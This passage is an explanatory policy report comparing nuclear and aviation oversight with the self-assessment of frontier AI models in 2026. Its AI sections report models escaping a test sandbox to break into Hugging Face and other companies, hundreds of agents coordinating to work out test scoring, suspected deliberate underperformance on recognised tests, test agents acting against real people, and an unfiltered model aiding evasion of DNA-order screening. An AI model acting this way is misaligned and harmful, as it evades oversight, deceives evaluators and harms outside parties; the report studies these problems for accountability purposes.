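The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. The agency normally completes three to six rules a year, and each takes five to seven years. By May it was working on 33 at once. Nieh denied that the agency was rushing, saying that much of the technical work was more than a decade old, but admitted that some rules would miss the deadline.

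| Date in 2026 | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March | Part 53, final | A licensing route for reactors of any type or size |
| By May | Part 57, proposed | A simpler route for small, low-risk reactors |
| 1 July | Licensing overhaul, proposed | 17 measures covering siting, design changes, emergency planning and more |
| October | Demonstration data, final | Reuse of results from Energy and Defense Department reactors |
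| 3 November | Contested hearings, final | Three tracks with strict deadlines |

Part 53 owes less to Trump than its timing suggests. Congress ordered it in 2019, and the NRC finished about 21 months early.

The July overhaul would require the NRC to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks" and make it harder for the agency to demand design changes once construction has begun. Companies would spend less on precautions against events that will almost certainly never happen. But regulators can misjudge which events deserve attention, as the NRC did with small leaks before Three Mile Island.

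The hearing rules affect outsiders who want to challenge a licence. The NRC expects most cases to finish within about 13 months, and its staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for the other parties. A shorter hearing gives opponents less time to find experts, and the doubts of the AEC's own laboratories came out during its long hearings on emergency cooling. But the NRC responded to criticism. National Law Review (2026) notes that it dropped plans to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers and to make challengers argue their whole case before learning whether the NRC would hear it. It also left the test for who may bring a challenge unchanged.

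On 9 November the NRC issued Long Mott Energy a permit for Dow's site, the third it had granted to an advanced reactor project in 2026. None of the three allows a reactor to operate. The agency had also approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan and renewed 18 operating licences in the year to May.

### The radiation model the NRC kept

The NRC sets its dose limits on the assumption that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, with no safe threshold. Trump's order said this linear no-threshold model lacks a sound scientific basis and told the NRC to reconsider it and consider fixed limits instead. The NRC responded on 1 July 2026 by proposing to remove the related requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which officials said had led to open-ended demands at very low doses. But it kept the model and the existing dose limits.

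The NRC conceded that the model has limits at very low doses and said it had "not identified a suitable alternative". Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* calls this defiance and cites contrary findings from researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, who reported that studies had generally found no statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirem received slowly. They recommended a limit of 500 millirem a year for the public, five times the present limit.

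The critics may be right about the lowest doses. But many people develop cancer anyway, so a study could easily miss a small increase, and a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the risk is zero. Given this uncertainty, the NRC could reasonably keep its model until somebody offers a better one.

The word "ignores" is also unfair, because the order told the NRC to reconsider the model and the agency did. But Trump had made clear what answer he wanted, and an agency that had given up its independence would probably have found a reason to agree with him. The NRC still has to adopt a final rule, and its commissioners will vote knowing that the president can probably dismiss them.

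## Who assesses frontier AI models now?

The NRC may be keener to approve reactors than it used to be, but a company still needs its licence to run a commercial one. AI models need no such licence. OpenAI neither needed nor had any government's approval when it released its new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026.

### Who judged GPT-6.2 Astra safe enough?

On the day of the release, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards. It covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI rates these capabilities as High or Critical under its own Preparedness Framework.

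The company also judged whether the model had reached those levels. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the card's wording: "we determined" that the model was Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas. The Critical rating did not block the release. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards of its own choosing and planned to limit the version with the fewest cybersecurity restrictions to a small approved group.

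OpenAI chose and ran its own tests of self-improvement. In one, the model had to use code and logs to work out why some of OpenAI's research experiments had failed. An outsider would have needed the company's private records to build that test.

OpenAI also reported outside results for the other two areas, biology and cybersecurity. In biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous Astra model, while OpenAI's own tests showed very little. In cybersecurity, the security firm Irregular found no improvement, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed the model at the frontier. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is a guess, though OpenAI reported more signs that this model could tell when it was being tested.

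SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an outside tester's finding led OpenAI to supply a new version of a model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to the model on 26 October and chose its own methods. One of the versions OpenAI provided lacked the separate filters that screen requests. When SecureBio asked that version for help evading the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA, it refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of the requests.

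Versions with all their safeguards switched on had refused throughout, so SecureBio repaired only a second line of defence. The repair was still useful, because attackers sometimes get past filters. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. If it had found something worse, it could have warned OpenAI but not stopped the launch.

OpenAI could have stopped the release of its new Astra model, as it had with the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". A developer's self-assessment can therefore lead it to cancel a release, even when that is costly. But OpenAI made both decisions by its own standard, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and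 competing with Anthropic for customers.

### What private evaluators see and publish

Much safety testing still takes place inside AI companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers give outsiders private information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. The paper ranks outside assessments on four levels of assurance and places the best practice as of January 2026 at the lowest level.

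METR, a non-profit evaluator, has since had unusually deep access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held around 15 interviews and studied unpublished data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so the company stood to gain from a reassuring report.

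Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

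The access led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report. Companies need to be able to revise thresholds as they learn more, but a developer close to a threshold also has a reason to move it.

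A rough calculation shows how close the judgement was. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Opus 5.5 model stated that internal measures did not show AI doubling the company's pace of development over a sustained period. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to

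1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate,

which is below double. At the top of the range the result is 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 ≈ 2.4, which is above it. Two honest assessors could disagree, so it matters who decides. Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026)) and again decided that they had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that decision, though he accepted the company's judgements on biological weapons and misalignment.

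Some evaluators also sell their services to the industry they rate. On 1 December Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards with 17 benchmarks. The company pays for the tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also carries out private evaluations for AI labs. In the tracker's first results, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the least likely to cheat by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The ranking may well be right, and others can check the published results. But an evaluator that hopes for more private work has a reason to rate the leading labs leniently.

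### The British and American institutes

AISI receives public funding and can publish findings that are awkward for a developer. Two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI also cautioned that the model ran without its safeguards, that the network had no human defenders, and that a misconfigured router had made the attack easier than intended.

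AISI still depends on the companies for access before release, and they can withdraw it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By November, AISI was again testing both companies' flagship models before release, including Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

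The American institute is in a weaker position. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it receives $10 million a year, far less than AISI, and has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. The lack of a permanent director could also explain why the institute stopped publishing assessments.

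CAISSI has continued some of its work. It helped develop a test of how models handle chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its partner, the AI company Scale, evaluated about 30 models and announced the results.

### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had failed to notice that the controls on its test were inadequate.

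OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which it had not noticed at the time. The break-ins happened after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The claim fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Hugging Face noticed suspicious activity itself and disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's later report. Anthropic found its failures by looking through its own records and chose to disclose them, and no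 outside body had the job of finding them otherwise.

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored, whereas early accounts had said they were stealing the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main motive. METR has no legal right to investigate such an incident, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission.

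Official testers can make the same kind of mistake. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and had resumed most work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, including notifying the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

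### What the law requires

| Measure | Date | Main effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Must evaluate the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | Must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents |
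| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois's statute | Audits from 2028 | Must undergo audits |
| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | May give the government early access to a model |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Signatories promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a dangerous one could be in use for some time before the Commission acts.

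The state laws in force so far mostly make companies disclose what they have decided. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer writes the framework. Illinois goes further by requiring audits. How much the audits add will depend on how independent the auditors are and how much they can see.

President Trump's order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House settled the details in August. But it had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for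 testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what participating companies had agreed to. A bill introduced on 10 November, one of several now before Congress, would make reviews before release compulsory.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the September accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The promise of an external auditor could be valuable, but the accord is not legally enforceable, and the administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

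### Does any government AI body have a dual mandate?

The AEC had a dual mandate because it licensed the reactors it was promoting. AISI and CAISI license nothing, so neither has a dual mandate in that sense. They could still face a milder form of the same conflict if they were measuring the risks of an industry their governments wanted to grow.

The British government's founding paper of 2023 stated that AISI was not a regulator, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) repeats that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI's stated goal is to ensure that advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial", which includes no duty to help AI companies. But it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment to Britain. AISI's staff therefore answer to ministers who want the industry to succeed,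 much as the AEC's safety reviewers answered to commissioners who were building reactors. Because AISI has no power to refuse approval for a model, any pressure on it would concern what it tests and publishes.

CAISI's official aims include promotion. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it assigned the institute both to test models for national security risks and to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. If CAISI finds a serious weakness in an American model, the finding may give foreign regulators an argument for the kind of regulation CAISI is supposed to resist.

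The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having a dual mandate, because it enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models and also supports the development and use of AI in Europe. So far the most powerful models have come mainly from American companies, so enforcing the rules leniently for them would do little to help European developers. The conflict between the two roles would be greater if a European company made the most powerful models.

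### No authority to take back

The existing arrangements differ from the FAA's delegation to Boeing on most of the five questions about who appoints, pays, sees, decides and answers.

| | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | METR at Anthropic | AISI and CAISSI | Boeing's ODA unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | OpenAI | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | The government, but the developer must agree to early access | Boeing, with the FAA's approval |
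| Who pays? | OpenAI | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Taxpayers | Boeing |
| Who sees the evidence? | OpenAI | METR, and the public after Anthropic's redactions | Officials, as far as the developer allows | The unit, and the FAA on request |
| Who decides? | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer | The FAA, or the unit subject to reversal |
| Who answers for a mistake? | OpenAI | Anthropic for the model, METR for its report | The developer for the model, the institute for its testing | The FAA for the finding, Boeing for the aircraft |

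Boeing's unit members act for the FAA, which can reverse their decisions, but in most cases no public authority has delegated anything to an AI developer. OpenAI's staff applied the company's own thresholds in its name, and their conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra was fit for release had no official standing. Even the EU and California, which impose legal duties on developers, do not adopt a developer's safety findings as their own.

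Freedman and Hadfield point out that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural fault could fly. That is correct in law. The FAA approved MCAS, but it could at least respond to its mistake by grounding the MAX and taking back the job of issuing the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. If OpenAI's assessors made an equally bad mistake, no American agency could take back their authority to assess the next model, because none had given it to them.

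## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

People often cite the 737 MAX to argue for outside checks on AI developers. Brundage and colleagues conclude from it that letting a company certify its own product creates "dangerous conflicts of interest", and that a regulator without its own expertise may become a rubber stamp. The history supports the warning about expertise more strongly. Boeing's unit members did face pressure, but MCAS, the software behind both crashes, passed certification mainly because the FAA knew too little about it. Brundage and colleagues also write that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. The FAA had delegated 87% of the certification tasks by late 2016, but neither figure shows who examined MCAS.

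In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. The third party could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei therefore wants regulators to have the FAA's power to refuse approval, but not its practice of delegating certification work to the manufacturer. He adds that the most powerful AI may one day resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than an aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

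Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for any developer that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic has an interest in the details because the rules would apply to it. It can afford rules that might burden a smaller rival about to cross the threshold, and an official test could reassure its customers. But the rules would also let an agency stop Anthropic's releases, so self-interest does not fully explain the proposal.

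OpenAI published a lighter plan the same month, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The NRC also has deadlines now, but when it misses one, the reactor still has no licence. OpenAI reasonably wants to avoid a single gatekeeper, but Khan objects that the deadline rule would constrain developers least when the evaluators were busiest.

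Others have doubted that AI is ready for formal assessment. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasted AI with nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. Understanding AI's risks that well could take decades, so he proposed that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. Advocates of stricter rules would require developers to convince an independent body that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

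### Would the proposed safeguards have worked?

Anthropic suggests that governments explore licensing evaluators, who would have to certify their independence from developers. In aviation, a manufacturer once took nearly a year to suspend a unit member whom FAA engineers wanted removed. A regulator that could revoke his licence would have acted sooner. Licensing would have done little about MCAS, because the Boeing engineer who questioned its single sensor was competent enough to see the problem, but nobody required him to tell the FAA.

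A cooling-off period, which delays staff moves between a developer and its assessor, might have kept the AEC's promotional outlook from carrying over to the NRC, but the new agency would then have struggled to find qualified staff. Brundage and colleagues offer a compromise for AI, in which a developer's recent employees may do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

Pooled funding and random assignment are meant to stop evaluators from depending on the companies they judge. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so an evaluator could not win its next contract by being lenient. Independence is hard to achieve otherwise because there are so few developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, other industries typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of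 the firm's fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five leading developers and nobody else would get 20% of its fees from each.

These arrangements would have removed much of the pressure on Boeing's unit members, who depended on the company for their salaries. They might also have settled whether the AEC was punishing John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin when it cut their radiation research. But the FAA would not have learned through them about the pilot who reacted slowly to MCAS in a simulator. The arrangements also would not have changed the NRC's 2001 decision to let the owner of Davis-Besse delay an inspection, because the officials who made it did not work for the owner.

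The best argument for letting evaluators publish is the FAA's estimate of about 15 future MAX crashes, which stayed private for a year. If an outside evaluator who was free to publish had made that estimate, airlines and foreign regulators would have had a strong reason to ground the aircraft before the second crash. The AEC laboratories' doubts about emergency cooling might also have come out sooner. However, evaluators can't publish test results they have never seen.

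The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash, and the NRC could have shut down Davis-Besse, but both held back. A regulator therefore needs both the power to block and the will to use it. OpenAI's plan would have the head of the testing centre report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official, which would do nothing to ease the centre's existing conflict between testing AI and promoting it.

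One option in Anthropic's framework would let the agency use its power to block only for listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation, or when the developer or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, which is a realistic worry given Trump's threat to "decertify" Canadian aircraft. But under such a rule the FAA could not have grounded the MAX based on its own estimate of 15 crashes.

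### A model that changes after its assessment

Suppose a developer builds a model that writes and runs computer code. An assessor rates it safe, partly because it stops after 20 steps and cannot reach the internet. Customers trying an early version then complain that it abandons long jobs, so the engineers raise the limit to 200 steps, connect the model to the internet and record the change as "longer sessions". The launch is due the next month, and nobody repeats the assessment. The change has a sensible purpose, as the enlargement of MCAS did, but the safety rating depended partly on the old limits.

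An assessor in a company unit that acts for a regulator will probably hear about the change within days from the people who made it. The regulator will hear about it only if she or the company reports it. She may not see the danger, or she may see it but feel pressure not to report it because her manager wants to launch in May.

An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer has tested only the March version. It will learn of the change if the developer mentions it or the contract requires new tests. SecureBio could retest a version of GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI sent it one, but OpenAI had made that version safer and so had good reason to share it. A developer has less reason to send a version that might fail. If the evaluator finds the danger, the developer decides what to do about it and whom to hire next time.

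A government tester has no contract to lose but, like the FAA with MCAS, may have just as much trouble learning about the change. If it recognises the danger and has licensing power, it can refuse the release. Without that power, it can only give a warning.

To prevent the release, the assessor must learn of the change, recognise the danger and report it, and somebody with authority must then act. The invented numbers below show how the chances of these steps multiply together.

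| Assessor | Learns of the change | Recognises and reports the danger | Somebody acts | Release prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company unit member | 90% | 40% | 90% | 32% |
| Evaluator paid by the developer | 30% | 90% | 60% | 16% |
| Government tester with power to refuse | 30% | 90% | 90% | 24% |

Suppose a new rule cancelled the old assessment whenever the model changed, so that outsiders learned of changes 90% of the time. The paid evaluator's total would rise to 49% and the government tester's to 73%, but the company unit's would stay at 32%, because its member usually knew of changes already. A legal duty to report, with protection from retaliation, would raise the unit's total to 65% if it doubled the chance that she reported the danger.

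Brundage and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, under which an assessment lapses after any material change, but they concede that there is no agreed definition of a material change. Anthropic's framework would require a new public report when a model is "materially more capable" or has materially weaker safeguards, but the developer would be the first to judge whether either was true. Boeing made a similar judgement when it kept its hazard rating for the enlarged MCAS. Outsiders can check for some changes themselves with stampr-AI, a tool that looks for differences in a model's "fingerprint", though a difference does not show whether the new version is more dangerous.

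### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. They were right to worry, because an Accenture employee who upset Anthropic could put her firm's other business with Anthropic at risk,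 as well as the evaluation contract.

Six METR staff moved into Anthropic on better terms in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff cannot see customer data, privileged legal discussions or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove passages in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. Organisations in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, have weaker rights and need approval before they publish, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

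Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

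Assessors also have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

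OpenAI's staff may be reluctant to talk to assessors in any case. The company dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the two former employees will be careful about what they tell an assessor.

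| | Boeing's ODA unit member | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | The government | METR | Apollo |
| Access | An employee's | Daily presence at the plant | Close to an employee's, with listed exceptions | Selected models, records and staff |
| Who hears a warning | The FAA, often through Boeing's managers | The NRC | Anthropic, and the public after limited redactions | OpenAI, and the public after redactions |
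| Who can force a change | The FAA | The NRC | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI |

METR's team resembles resident inspectors more than Boeing's unit, because its members don't work for the company they examine and can see its daily work. But resident inspectors can call on an agency that can shut the plant, and the plant's owner cannot remove them. Apollo's rules on contact with staff resemble the arrangement at Boeing, where managers stood between the unit's members and the FAA's specialists.

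Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison shows the arrangement's weakness, because banks get much larger teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his view. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them said the agents' work was often wrong. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the investigators acknowledged these limits themselves. More people would help only if they knew what to look for. NRC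 inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen signs of corrosion but did not recognise their importance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A unit member at Boeing can check a burn test result against a fire-safety rule, but AI has few such rules. Khan notes that no accepted way exists to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, although OpenAI's plan depends on measuring both. By Karnofsky's reasoning, this favours self-assessment for now, because a rule written too early could require the wrong test. Written standards can also fail, as the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times did. Even without an agreed standard, an outside reviewer can check whether a developer has kept its own promises and whether its reasoning is sound.

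The lack of a standard for AI is a better argument against copying the FAA's delegation. A regulator normally delegates the finding of whether a product meets an existing standard. Without one, the company's assessors would also have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

Airlines make millions of flights a year, so regulators can compare many of their predictions with what happens. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, so estimates of that risk depend more on judgement, which commercial pressure can distort. This counts against self-assessment. Outsiders have no better data on such pandemics, but developers hold records of many smaller failures that outsiders have not seen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that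 showed a "loss of control". The number is an allegation, but even a few such incidents would be worth studying.

Anthropic's framework might miss some early warnings. It would require developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control would count only if it killed or injured somebody, or if the model had deceived its developer to get round its controls. A similar rule for reactors would have left out the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 because it hurt nobody, even though it was a missed warning of the accident at Three Mile Island.

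AI products also change much faster than aircraft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, whereas certifying the MAX took nearly five years. A developer can argue that only its own staff can keep up. However, the paper finds that the procedures for approving or stopping a release change much less often than the models do, so outsiders could examine those procedures less frequently. The FAA moved towards judging companies' systems instead of individual findings and missed serious faults, which suggests that an auditor would still have to test some of the models.

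Gomez and colleagues propose an audit team that reports to the developer's board, with outside specialists where needed. Such a team could follow changes as closely as Boeing's unit did and would have some protection from the managers running a launch. But the board also wants the company to make money, and no public authority would receive the team's findings.

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to recognise a test. Even a model that behaves consistently in tests may surprise people elsewhere. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. A good assessor therefore needs records of how the developer trained the model and how it behaves in everyday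 work. Developers can study both, which seems to give them an advantage, but Apollo is also due to look at both at OpenAI. A developer that wants to launch also has a reason to stop looking once a test result is reassuring.

The argument from expertise carries over from aviation almost unchanged, because the people who build a new AI model usually know the most about it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the non-profits and government institutes that specialise in evaluating frontier AI together have only a few hundred full-time staff. This shortage of outside experts is the strongest reason to rely on developers' own assessments, at least until more people have the skills.

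Khan replies that there are only about five leading developers, so a government could assess their models itself without creating a large private industry of evaluators. A draft bill in the House implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year. She thinks the main difficulties would be matching the industry's salaries and building secure computer systems. Many recruits would also come from the developers, which would bring back the problem that cooling-off periods are meant to solve.

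An outside assessor can know less than the developer, as long as it knows enough to ask good questions and understand the answers. Europe's small team did both when it reviewed the MAX with Boeing's data and simulator.
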